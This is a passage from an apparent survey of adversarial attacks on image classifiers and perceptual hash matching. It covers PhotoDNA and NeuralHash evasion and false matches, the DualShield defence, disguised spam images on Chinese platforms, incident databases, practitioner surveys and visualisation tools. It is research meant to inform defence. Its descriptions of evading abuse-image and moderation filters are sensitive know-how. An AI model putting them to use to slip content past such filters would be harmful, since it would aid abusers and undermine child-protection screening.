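Madden and colleagues left out white-box attacks because companies keep their matching software secret, but secrecy is no longer a safe assumption for PhotoDNA. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that produced the same output as PhotoDNA on a large set of test pictures. The paper's attacks had success rates at or near 100 per cent, both in making PhotoDNA miss a picture and in creating false matches. They needed only a personal laptop, whereas earlier attacks had taken hours on parallel machines and produced only approximate false matches.

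The team notified Microsoft before publishing. Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use, according to the security news site CyberInsider.

Deryck and colleagues also recovered the rough shapes in a picture from its hash, which PhotoDNA's designer had claimed was impossible. When Madden and colleagues tried something similar with celebrity portraits, the faces in the results were unrecognisable. A blurry reconstruction can reveal a picture's composition without identifying anyone in it, but even that weakens the argument that a company or government can hold hashes of private pictures without learning anything about them.

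### False matches without an attacker

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested Microsoft's PhotoDNA for errors on unaltered photographs. They computed hashes for 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces and compared every pair. The collection included at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, which PhotoDNA should have matched. Microsoft does not disclose its matching threshold, so they used two that earlier researchers had recommended.

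| Program | False matches between different pictures | Near-identical pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, stricter threshold | 1 pair | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, looser threshold | 32 pairs | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | 12 pairs | 64.7% |

The miss rate for NeuralHash is probably an overestimate, because Apple's documents describe accepting similar hashes as well as identical ones, which would have found more duplicates but also produced more false matches. In a collection of pictures without people, neither program made any false matches. Faces resemble one another, and the researchers found that NeuralHash gives them much less varied hashes than it gives other pictures.

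These results conflict with the figures that the programs' supporters quote. The European Commission told the European Parliament in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false-match rate was at most one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation in the report of how he reached it. They conclude that the true rate is many orders of magnitude higher.

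The size of the gap depends on whether the rate is per comparison or per picture. Comparing about 198,000 distinct pictures with one another takes almost 20 billion comparisons, so one false pair at the stricter threshold gives a rate of about one in 20 billion. That is fairly close to one in 50 billion, though a single event is a poor basis for an estimate. The looser threshold gives about one in 600 million. But when Farid, Microsoft and a US child-protection organisation set the original requirement for PhotoDNA in 2008, they defined it in terms of misclassified pictures. A platform compares every uploaded picture with its whole list, so the rate per picture would be higher than the rate per comparison.

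If p is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the list has N entries, an unrelated upload has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^N of matching at least one entry, or roughly p × N when p × N is small. With a list of one million face pictures, PhotoDNA would wrongly flag 0.005 per cent of uploaded face pictures at the stricter threshold and 0.16 per cent at the looser one, and NeuralHash would wrongly flag 0.06 per cent. Out of 100 million such uploads, that is about 5,000, 160,000 and 60,000 false matches.

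Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also give a much higher estimate of 16.1 per cent for PhotoDNA at the looser threshold. They assume that the software compares 100 million pictures with one another, so the estimate would apply to a platform only if its list were about that long.

All these estimates assume that listed and uploaded pictures resemble celebrity portraits. Most of the portraits show people facing the camera, and more than 70 per cent show white people. The researchers asked organisations with access to real abuse material to help with a more direct test, but had received no positive reply when they submitted their paper. As partial support, they cite Meta's reported false-positive rate of 0.12 per cent for 2024, after appeals. If that is a share of the pictures Meta acted on, as appeal figures usually are, it cannot be compared with a share of all uploads.

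Apple acknowledged the problems and told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. NeuralHash is still installed on Apple devices, although Apple has not said what it is for. A newer version performed much the same. The researchers report constructive discussions with Microsoft and say that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

### Human review and second checks

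Human review before the platform acts is a good remedy for false matches, accidental or deliberate, but it does nothing about evasion.

Review can also harm the people whose pictures it clears. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that a platform may suspend an account while it investigates, which can cut the owner off from personal files and damage their reputation. On an ordinary server, the company already holds the picture, but on an encrypted service, review would require exposing a picture that only the sender and recipient could otherwise have seen.

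As a further safeguard, Apple's plan required a minimum number of matches, which its engineers have put at around 30, before anyone could look at an account's pictures. Apple said that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was below one in a trillion per year. This claim is about whole accounts, so an error rate for single pictures does not refute it. Someone who stored 10,000 face photographs, each with the 0.06 per cent chance of a false match estimated above, would have six false matches on average. If the matches were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be about three in a trillion. They would not be independent, though, because people take many similar photographs of the same faces, and if one matches by mistake, the others may too.

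Requiring a minimum number of matches also makes it easier for deliberate offenders to avoid detection. Jain and colleagues modelled users who each share 1,000 pictures. Users whose pictures included 100 altered illegal ones were about as likely to reach any given number of matches as users with none.

A platform can also check images with a second hash function. If it requires both functions to match, accidental false matches become rarer, but a copy that evades either one gets through. If it accepts a match from either, evasion becomes harder, but false matches become more common. Requiring both makes most sense when a match leads directly to a penalty, and accepting either makes most sense when a match only sends the image to a reviewer.

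Researchers and child-protection groups disagree about whether such safeguards are enough. An open letter to EU institutions, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 signatories on 1 December. They warn that attackers could generate false accusations against hundreds of thousands of users, and ask that scanning be limited to the messages of suspects already identified by courts or similar authorities. Preneel is one of the letter's press contacts and Leblanc-Albarel signed it, so it is not independent support for their studies. The warning is plausible if platforms penalise users automatically, but much less so if someone looks at each picture first. Even then, many deliberate false matches could take up reviewers' time.

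The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse material, agrees in *Separating fact from fiction* that detection needs human oversight and a way for people to challenge false positives. It argues that giving up detection would make it harder to protect victims and to intervene when children are in immediate danger.

Matching is also used where the balance of harms is different. StopNCII.org lets people hash their own intimate pictures without the pictures leaving their device, so that participating companies can block copies. Microsoft says in *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* that it will automate removals where appropriate and keep human review for reported cases. A false match here may remove a lawful picture, but it does not in itself suggest that the user has committed a child sex offence.

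### DualShield and its side effects

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) describes DualShield, a defence designed to make matching harder to evade without replacing the hash function. Before a picture goes online, the software adds a faint adversarial perturbation that makes later copies easier to match. When someone uploads a possible copy, the software adds random noise to both pictures and compares their hashes. It repeats this many times and accepts the majority result.

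The researchers tested DualShield with eight neural-network hash functions on two collections of photographs and one of AI-generated images. The table shows the average share of attacks that caused a missed match at each of three attack strengths.

| Defence | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Repeated comparison only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Full DualShield | 11.8% | 1.3% |

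One of the eight functions matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without DualShield, so it is useless for moderation in that configuration. Its attack success rate with DualShield was therefore zero. Excluding this function raises the full defence's average attack success rates slightly, to 13.5 per cent for white-box attacks and 1.5 per cent for black-box ones. The strongest white-box attacks still succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on average, although they visibly damaged the pictures.

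DualShield also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If random noise has strength σ and at least a share p of the noisy comparisons give a match, no change to the upload smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the match into a miss. R is a distance between pictures, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 when half the comparisons match and about 1 when 84 per cent do, so a more decisive majority gives a larger guarantee. The software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

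The average guaranteed distance was about 0.3, but even the weakest attacks in the tests could make changes more than 100 times as large. Resistance to those attacks was therefore shown by experiment, not by the proof. The proof covers missed matches but not false ones, so the function that matched everything received as large a guarantee as the others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, had earlier obtained guarantees by training new hash functions, whereas DualShield can be added to an existing one.

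DualShield's main side effect is that it makes some programs worse at recognising ordinary edited copies. Across the eight programs, the average share of edited copies that went unmatched rose from about 0.25 to 6 per cent. For SSCD, a program for detecting copied images, the share rose from 0.5 to 23.6 per cent. A platform that faces many casual re-uploads and few skilled attackers could miss more pictures with this defence than without it. False matches between unrelated pictures hardly changed.

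The added perturbation is also sometimes visible. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, protected pictures scored 0.99 and 0.92 with two of the functions. With two others, the pictures scored only 0.73 and 0.70, and their textures changed noticeably. Repeating each comparison many times takes more computing power, which Sun and colleagues list as a problem for future work.

DualShield suits photographers or publishers who can protect a picture before releasing it, but not abuse material that is already circulating, because nobody can alter the first copy. Repeated comparison could still help with such material, but it needs noisy versions of the listed picture. Platforms normally hold only the picture's hash, so the organisation that keeps the original would have to compute many hashes for each picture. The tests did not include PhotoDNA itself.

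### Classifiers for new pictures

A safety classifier cannot rely on an earlier human decision about the same image, so its ordinary accuracy matters as much as its resistance to attack. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested both in *UnsafeBench*, using about 10,000 real and AI-generated images labelled safe or unsafe across 11 categories, including sexual, violent and hateful content. They compared five widely used classifiers with three built on vision-language models, and concluded that existing classifiers did not handle the full range of unsafe images effectively. AI-generated images were particularly difficult because they differ from photographs in quality, style and layout. An uploader can therefore get an unsafe generated image past a classifier without trying to fool it.

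In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) tested 33 existing models on pictures that had been drastically and visibly altered but whose subject a person could still recognise. The alterations were modelled on those people use to get past platform filters, which makes the test closer to the moderation problem than the tiny perturbations of most laboratory work. The pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so the benchmark measures whether a model still recognises an ordinary subject, not whether a platform would have blocked a harmful picture.

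A vision-language model can apply a policy written in ordinary language, so a platform could change its rules without training a new classifier. But GPT-4o's results in Burbano and colleagues' driving experiments showed that a more capable model is not necessarily more resistant to attack. Researchers would have to test whether this also holds for content moderation.

The open letter argues that nobody can yet reliably detect new abuse material with error rates below a few per cent. The IWF says that tools for finding such material are becoming more effective. Both could be right, because illegal pictures are such a small share of the total that even an accurate classifier may flag mostly lawful ones.

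## Field studies, incident records and surveys of practitioners

Because laboratory experiments and product tests only show which attacks are possible, researchers have looked for evidence of real attacks by collecting disguised pictures from live websites, reading a security company's logs, searching incident databases and questioning the people who build AI systems. The evidence is best for content moderation, because a picture that gets past a filter appears online, where researchers can collect it.

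### Disguised advertisements on Chinese social media

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied sexual pictures that spammers post as advertisements. The spammers need each picture to get past a filter while people can still see what it shows and read the contact details on it. Between March and August 2018, the researchers downloaded 4,042,698 pictures from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese discussion site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. On Tieba, their software repeatedly checked the newest posts in 63 of the busiest forums to collect pictures before moderators removed them.

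They then wrote a program to search the collection for pictures that contained text or a QR code. It located the people in these pictures and checked each person separately, so that disguises elsewhere in the picture had less effect. It ran the remaining pictures through four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and flagged only those that at least one detector missed. It flagged 4,353 pictures, or about one in 930 of the collection.

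| Alteration | Share of the flagged pictures |
|---|---|
| Visible noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Fading the picture over another | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many pictures had several alterations, and 816 had at least three. Anyone could see these changes, unlike those in Szegedy and colleagues' laboratory pictures.

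The four detectors each recognised between 28.5 and 39.7 per cent of the flagged pictures, and none recognised the 35.6 per cent that evaded them all. These figures understate how well the detectors performed, because the program had already discarded every picture that all four caught. The collection also lacks pictures that the platforms blocked before publication, so it cannot show how often a disguise works.

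The total of 4,353 is uncertain too. The researchers tried their program on 500 pictures they had labelled by hand, half of them disguised advertisements. It found 212 of the 250 advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 of the other 250. At that error rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 pictures in the full collection. Either the ordinary pictures in the trial were unusually difficult, or the researchers removed most of the errors by hand.

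Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures that had fooled all four detectors with changes a person could hardly see, but found none. To check that their program could detect such pictures, they made 200 with a standard laboratory method aimed at Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, while their program caught 196. They concluded that spammers probably used a fixed set of tricks rather than computing their alterations. However, they searched only pictures that had fooled all four detectors. Such a change designed for one detector might not have fooled the other three, in which case the search would have missed it.

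The spammers seem to have posted many versions of the same picture because they didn't know how the filters worked. The largest campaign used 1,325 pictures, of which 1,238 were the same image disguised in different ways. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted such pictures, but 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

These numbers do not apply to other countries. In a smaller check of 80,000 pictures on Twitter, the researchers found only six disguised advertisements, or about one in 13,000. They think this is because China bans explicit content more strictly, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise it.

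### Whether attackers need invisible changes

The spammers' behaviour fits the argument of Gilmer and colleagues that real attackers rarely need to make changes nobody can see. Gilmer's group classified attackers by what an altered input has to preserve. A spammer can design a picture from scratch as long as it delivers the message, and a thief who holds a fake face up to a stolen phone has no human observer to deceive, so neither has to produce something indistinguishable from a particular original.

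In one example from Gilmer and colleagues, a group banned from a site wants to get any one member past its face-recognition cameras. The guards do not know the banned faces, but they would stop anyone whose face was covered or who behaved oddly. Any disguise that looks like an ordinary face will do, and the group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise. If the attacker instead has to pass as a particular authorised person, a guard may compare the visitor with the photograph on file. Gilmer and colleagues think a realistic mask would then be a better choice than the printed spectacle frames that Sharif and colleagues tested, because the mask could also fool the guard.

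The argument is less convincing for road signs. Drivers would notice a covered or knocked-down stop sign, and one would probably report it, but a pattern that only software misreads could remain in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. They argue that an attacker would prefer a subtle change but does not need one, so a defence against subtle changes alone would not stop the attack.

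In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) extended the criticism from how attacks look to how people make them. A gradient shows, for each pixel, how much a classifier's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Most laboratory attacks use the gradient to decide which pixels to change and in which direction.

To see whether real attackers do the same, the researchers examined the logs of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to inspect a picture of each page. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial. The attackers changed the style of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, cropped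 the logo or other content in 20, and left out the company's name in 16.

The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had used gradients to produce such simple changes, but no one can tell from a finished image how it was made. They wrote that they could be certain only by asking the attacker. In a conference talk on this work, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

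The study would also have missed any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as genuine, because the researchers inspected only pages about which it was uncertain. Successful computed attacks can cause such confident errors, as Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits did.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue, independently of those logs, that an attacker has to defeat a whole system, of which the classifier may be a small part. Facebook, for instance, uses a nudity classifier as the last line of defence, after checking whether a bot is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves unlike a normal user. If Facebook removes a spammer's picture, the spammer cannot tell which check caught it. Many black-box attacks also need rapid repeated attempts, which are themselves grounds for blocking. Researchers seldom test attacks under such conditions. Of 88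 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63 per cent used image data, but only 20 per cent included experiments on a real system.

### The case for worst-case tests

Researchers who defend worst-case testing argue that a system's security should not depend on attackers being unskilled or not knowing its design. A classifier that withstands the best possible attack within some limit will also withstand every weaker attack within that limit. Testing only against attacks in use today does not provide this assurance. Companies also cannot rely on keeping a design secret, as the publication of PhotoDNA's workings showed.

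An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which studies malware rather than images, notes that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. Gradients mainly help the attacker find useful changes sooner.

The reply is sound only for inputs within the limit, because the margin covers no others. The spammers' blurred and partly covered pictures lie far outside the limits laboratories normally use. Yuan and colleagues expected existing defences against adversarial examples to do even worse on such pictures, because the pictures differ so much more from the originals. A high score against tiny changes is therefore poor evidence that a filter will stop the pictures platforms are known to receive.

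A separate reply is that automation lowers the skill an attacker needs. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), another study of malicious software, points out that computers can run such attacks automatically and on a large scale. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had AI coding assistants write all the code for their licence-plate border.

A 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed gives some idea of how much automation reduces the human effort an attack needs. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same but evaded seven detectors. They could query the detectors as often as they liked, though fewer queries meant a better ranking. Four teams evaded every detector with every page. The winners, two security experts, used 320 queries but submitted their last entry on the 42nd and final day. A contestant working alone finished in 12 days with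 608 queries. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, apparently by automating the work, which would have required little human effort.

In this contest, automation replaced expertise with a large number of attempts, which a platform could limit. Even with automation, someone still has to turn the method into a usable tool. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial example takes much less work than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them. Coding assistants may have reduced that work since then.

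In the neighbouring field of network intrusion detection, there is still no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade detection software, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). The paper bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, not on a new search.

### What incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, is the best-known public record of harm involving AI. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" gave two results and "adversarial machine learning" gave six. They found no evidence of a real incident caused by an adversarial example.

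By March 2026 the database had grown to 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The 2022 search covered less than a third of those reports, so it cannot show whether the database now includes a confirmed attack on a car, a surveillance camera or an upload filter. The two keywords were also narrow, because a journalist would be more likely to write that someone had "tricked" a camera than to use either term.

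*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents, with entry counts from July 2026. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 31 case studies. These case studies cover many kinds of attack and draw on research papers as well as news reports, so 31 is not the number of real attacks or of attacks on image classifiers.

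Authorities such as the city of San Francisco collect reports about self-driving cars, but Bieringer and colleagues class such accident reporting as concerned with malfunctions, not security. An investigator might establish that a car failed to detect a sign with a sticker on it. To call this an attack, the investigator would also need to know that the sticker caused the failure and that someone put it there for that purpose, since it could also be graffiti or an advertisement.

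The definition of a security incident that Bieringer and colleagues propose excludes cases that cause no harm, for example to people, property or infrastructure. If stickers hid a stop sign from a car but the driver saw it and braked, the event would reveal a vulnerability without counting as an incident. The misreading of McAfee's speed-limit sign would likewise reveal only a vulnerability.

### Why an empty record is weak evidence

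People can report an attack only if someone notices it. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the AI Incident Database receives its entries from journalists, users and researchers, who can rarely see inside the systems involved. A driver may not notice that the dashboard has failed to show a stop sign, and one who does will probably blame the camera. A licence-plate reader creates a record when it detects a vehicle, so a vehicle it misses leaves no record to review. On a platform, an image that gets past the filter looks like any other upload until a user complains.

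Companies could find some of these cases in their own logs, but most databases rely on news articles rather than reports from the organisations involved. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that there is no widely shared practice for reporting AI incidents, as there is for ordinary software flaws. Bieringer and colleagues expect first-hand reports to become more common as laws such as the EU's AI Act require them. The duty they cite applies to providers of general-purpose AI, so it would not by itself cover the maker of a road-sign classifier.

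A simple calculation shows how much an empty record can establish. If each attack has a chance q of someone recognising and reporting it, and the attacks are independent, the chance that N attacks leave no report is

(1 − q)^N.

If q, the chance that an attack is reported, is 1 per cent, 100 attacks would leave no report 37 per cent of the time, and 500 attacks less than 1 per cent of the time. An empty record is therefore some evidence against frequent attacks that people can recognise, but very little evidence against rare attacks or attacks that nobody would notice, for which q is close to zero.

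Evidence from content moderation shows how large the gap between actual and recorded attacks can be. In 2018, Yuan and colleagues searched two websites for disguised pictures and found more than 4,000. Four years later, the two keyword searches of the AI Incident Database returned at most eight results for all uses of AI.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never publish. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed the lead model developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, three said they secured their machine-learning systems and 22 said they did not. (The paper's introduction counts 25 of the 28 as lacking the right tools, apparently by including the three government bodies that gave no clear answer.) Only five of the 28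 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said their main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

The researchers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and six chose model theft. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical adversarial examples. These answers are weak evidence about cars and cameras, because ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies and none made a physical product such as a car or drone. The question about securing systems was also general, so the three organisations that answered positively may not all test their classifiers with adversarial inputs.

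In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who worked with AI whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said yes, but their descriptions suggest that considerably fewer had experienced this.

| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 3 |
| Poisoned training data | 2 |
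| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other attacks not specific to AI | 4 |
| No usable description | 9 |

One of the three adversarial inputs involved job seekers who tried to manipulate a recruitment system. The other two concerned image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and the people who reported these errors doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The survey therefore produced no clear case of a deliberate attack on an image classifier, although some of the nine people who gave no details may have encountered one.

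One participant had seen adversarial inputs and poisoning in a penetration test, a simulated attack that an organisation arranges on its own systems. Another had watched users carry out a black-box attack by hand, trying different comments to find out what would trigger the company's abuse and spam filters and then sharing what they had learned.

Participants who thought adversarial inputs were irrelevant to their work mostly said that outsiders could not reach the data their models processed (11 answers), that the attack did not fit their use of AI (10), or that nobody would have a motive (7). The first reason would not apply to a road sign, a licence plate or an upload, which outsiders control by design. Only about eight of the 139 participants worked for computer-vision organisations. The researchers also included an invented attack to check the answers. Participants rated it well below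 the real ones, but some still reported high concern about it.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) ran a larger survey to examine whether researchers assume realistic attackers. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, they asked 271 practitioners about who could access their models, training data and outputs, and compared the answers with researchers' assumptions about six kinds of attack. All six were possible in at least some of the systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would in practice. Black-box studies in particular assumed more queries than practitioners' systems would normally allow. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs, or not access it at all. Since some published attacks need only a few queries, Grosse and colleagues concluded that companies still need defences.

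## Visualisation tools and the studies of their users

Few of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed knew much about attacks on machine learning. Researchers have built interactive programs to make such attacks easier to understand. The user picks an image and an attack, and the program shows how the classifier's answer changes or which parts of the network respond differently. Developers might use these programs to find weaknesses in their own models, and auditors might use them to gather evidence about other people's. Newcomers can also learn from them that such attacks exist, and most of the evidence from users concerns this last use.

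### Comparing pictures and answers

The simplest design puts the original and the altered picture side by side. *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND* (Norton and Qi, 2017) describes a web page that does this for handwritten digits. A bar chart under each picture shows the probability the network assigns to each of the ten digits. The user chooses a digit, an attack and its strength, and may see the network label a recognisable 6 as a 5. Norton and Qi tested the program's speed and the success rate of a faster attack, but not whether users learned anything. Drawing the pictures in the user's browser instead of on the server cut the average wait from 4.8 to 3.3 seconds.

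*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) points out that people can easily see the changes to these black-and-white digits. A learner might wrongly conclude that altered pictures are always easy to spot. But if the change is invisible, the two pictures look identical and explain very little.

Their own tool, AdvEx, shows an attack's effect on a whole collection of pictures and on two networks at once. Bar charts give each network's accuracy before and after the attack. A scatter plot shows each picture as a dot and places dots close together if the network represents their pictures similarly. The left half of each dot is coloured by the true class and the right half by the predicted class. As the user increases the attack's strength, dots move and their right halves change colour. Clicking on a dot shows the original picture, the added perturbation, the altered picture and the network's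 confidence in every class.

AdvEx lets users compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one and see that the same attack affects them differently. It can display at most 12 classes, because people have trouble telling more colours apart. Eykholt and colleagues' classifier for American road signs had 17 classes, so a user could examine only some of them at a time.

*AdvAttackVis* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar tool that also trains the attack. The team included staff from a Chinese police college, a local public security bureau and the surveillance-camera maker Dahua, but they demonstrated the tool on handwritten digits, not camera footage. Their attack changed the label of 99.6 per cent of 2,075 digits. The tool let them examine the seven failures, and in each one the network's confidence had fallen from 100 per cent to at most 73 per cent, which the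 success rate alone would not show. The tool also draws saliency maps, which can be misleading. Ding and colleagues say their example demonstrates the tool's usability, but they report no test with users.

### Tracing an attack through a network

Other tools show what happens inside the network, which consists of layers of small computing units. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and units in later layers to things such as faces or wheels. These tools often use feature visualisation, which shows what a unit responds to by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible.

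*Massif* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) sorts units by how they react to an attack. Units that respond only to ordinary pictures appear in blue on the left, those that respond only to altered pictures appear in orange on the right, and those that respond to both appear in purple in the middle. Pointing at a unit shows its strongest connections to the previous layer and pieces of real photographs that excite it.

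The team illustrates Massif with an invented user, Hailey, who wants to know why a network labels altered images of pandas "armadillo". She finds that the attack excites three units, which seem to respond to scales, baskets and bumpy textures. Even a weak attack excites the "scales" unit, so she decides to examine it first, but the example ends before she repairs anything.

Das, Park and colleagues (2020) extended this design in *Bluff* to compare weaker and stronger versions of an attack. They counted the units that the attack strongly excited but were unimportant for ordinary pictures of either class.

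| Change of label | Units excited by the weaker attack | Units excited by the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback snake to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

For the snakes, these units seemed to respond to things such as spider legs, blue birds and car bonnets. Das and colleagues conclude that weaker attacks combine many unrelated features. This fits the idea that adversarial perturbations work by adding up many small effects, but the team reports only three pairs of classes, one network and one attack. A unit that responds more strongly during an attack may also have little to do with the wrong label. Testing this would require switching the unit off to see whether the correct label returned, a feature the team planned to add.

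AEVis, the tool in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), searches for the smallest set of units that can preserve the network's answer. The researchers call these units and their connections a datapath. A user can compare the datapaths for an ordinary image of a panda, an altered panda image that the network labels as a guenon monkey, and an image of a real guenon. The altered image's datapath starts out like the ordinary panda's but ends up close to the guenon's.

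An expert who used AEVis to examine an adversarial picture of a panda concluded that the network had missed the panda's ear and detected a monkey's face in the top right corner, where a dark strip between two lighter ones resembled a guenon's face. For an extended version of the work, published under the same title, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) asked the same expert to look at the picture again. This time he noticed that the unaltered picture had the same strips, yet they had not activated the network's monkey-face units. He traced the error to an earlier layer, where the perturbation had made the network detect an eye in a small region.

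The first explanation was plausible but incomplete. The second may also be incomplete, because the case study did not include a test of whether removing the "eye" restored the original label. In the 2018 study, a second expert gave the altered panda to another network, which labelled it "beagle", apparently because it misidentified the panda's black ear as a dog's nose. The same adversarial input can therefore cause errors in two networks for apparently different reasons, so an explanation of one network's mistake may not apply to the other.

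The panda may also be an unusually clear case. Cao and colleagues made altered pictures from 100 classes and used a program to search for the same pattern of paths moving apart and then merging. They compared each altered picture with the five most similar ordinary pictures of the class it was mistaken for. They found an average of 0.21 such patterns per altered picture, so at most about one in five altered pictures showed the pattern at all. An earlier method of finding datapaths detected only 0.12 per picture. However, the program counted only patterns with a steady trend over the network's last eight layers, so it would have missed less regular cases.

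### How a baseball turned a whale into a shark

An activation atlas is a map of the patterns that a network has learned to respond to. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made atlases of InceptionV1, a photograph classifier. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded how the units in one layer responded at a random spot in each photograph. A program then placed similar responses close together on a map and divided the map into a grid. For each square, it averaged the responses and generated an image of what would produce that average, labelled with the class that the average most supported. One area of the map shows animal heads, for example, and others show fruit, water or printed text.

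The researchers also made maps that compare two classes. In the map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for baseball stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to classify the picture as a shark.

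Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top classification changed to "great white shark" when the baseball was small and to "baseball" when it was larger.

The researchers found other examples in the same way. The network appeared to identify a scuba diver's air tank partly with units that it also used for steam locomotives. Adding noodles, which the map associated with woks, was less effective at changing the label of a frying pan. The researchers tested ten additions on 1,000 photographs each, and the label changed to the intended one in about two in five cases. This rose to about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also tried patches of random noise, to check whether the additions worked merely by covering part of the original object.

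The baseball example shows that this network can label a picture "great white shark" when nothing in it is shaped like a shark. A developer could then test the network on photographs of sharks with their mouths closed, or of other sea animals near red and white objects. If it misclassified these too, the developer could add similar pictures to its training data. The article does not report that anyone tried this repair.

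Carter and colleagues say that computed adversarial patches work far more reliably than their pasted objects. The example is interesting because people predicted the error by looking at an atlas, without a computer search for the best attack. Not every comparison of two classes revealed such an error, and the researchers tested only one network. An atlas also shows only responses to the photographs used to make it, so an attack that produced an unusual combination of responses might not appear on it.

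### What people learned from AdvEx

AdvEx has the most detailed user study of any of these tools. The study, by You and colleagues, recruited 12 people from a university, aged 21 to 31, who had some experience of machine learning but were unfamiliar with attacks on it. Participants took a nine-question quiz, then had five minutes for a tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore one simple attack with AdvEx, though they used about 16 minutes on average. Afterwards they took a 19-question quiz that repeated the first nine questions and added ten. Each participant received $15, and the three who did best in the quizzes received another $10.

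Four of the repeated questions were about basic machine learning and checked the participants' background and attention. The other five, and all ten new ones, covered material that AdvEx teaches. The researchers left two participants out of the main analysis because, in the first quiz, these two had answered fewer than half of those four basic questions correctly.

| Average score | Before | After |
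|---|---|---|
| Material taught by AdvEx, main analysis (10 people) | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| Check questions, main analysis | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Material taught by AdvEx, all 12 people | 51.7% | 90.0% |
| Check questions, all 12 people | 75.0% | 77.1% |

The improvement on the taught material is very unlikely to be due to chance. The check scores hardly changed, which suggests that the participants did not just try harder the second time. The repeated questions cannot explain much of the gain either. A score of 93.3 per cent is 14 out of 15, so even if everyone answered all five repeated questions correctly, they must have got about nine of the ten new ones right.

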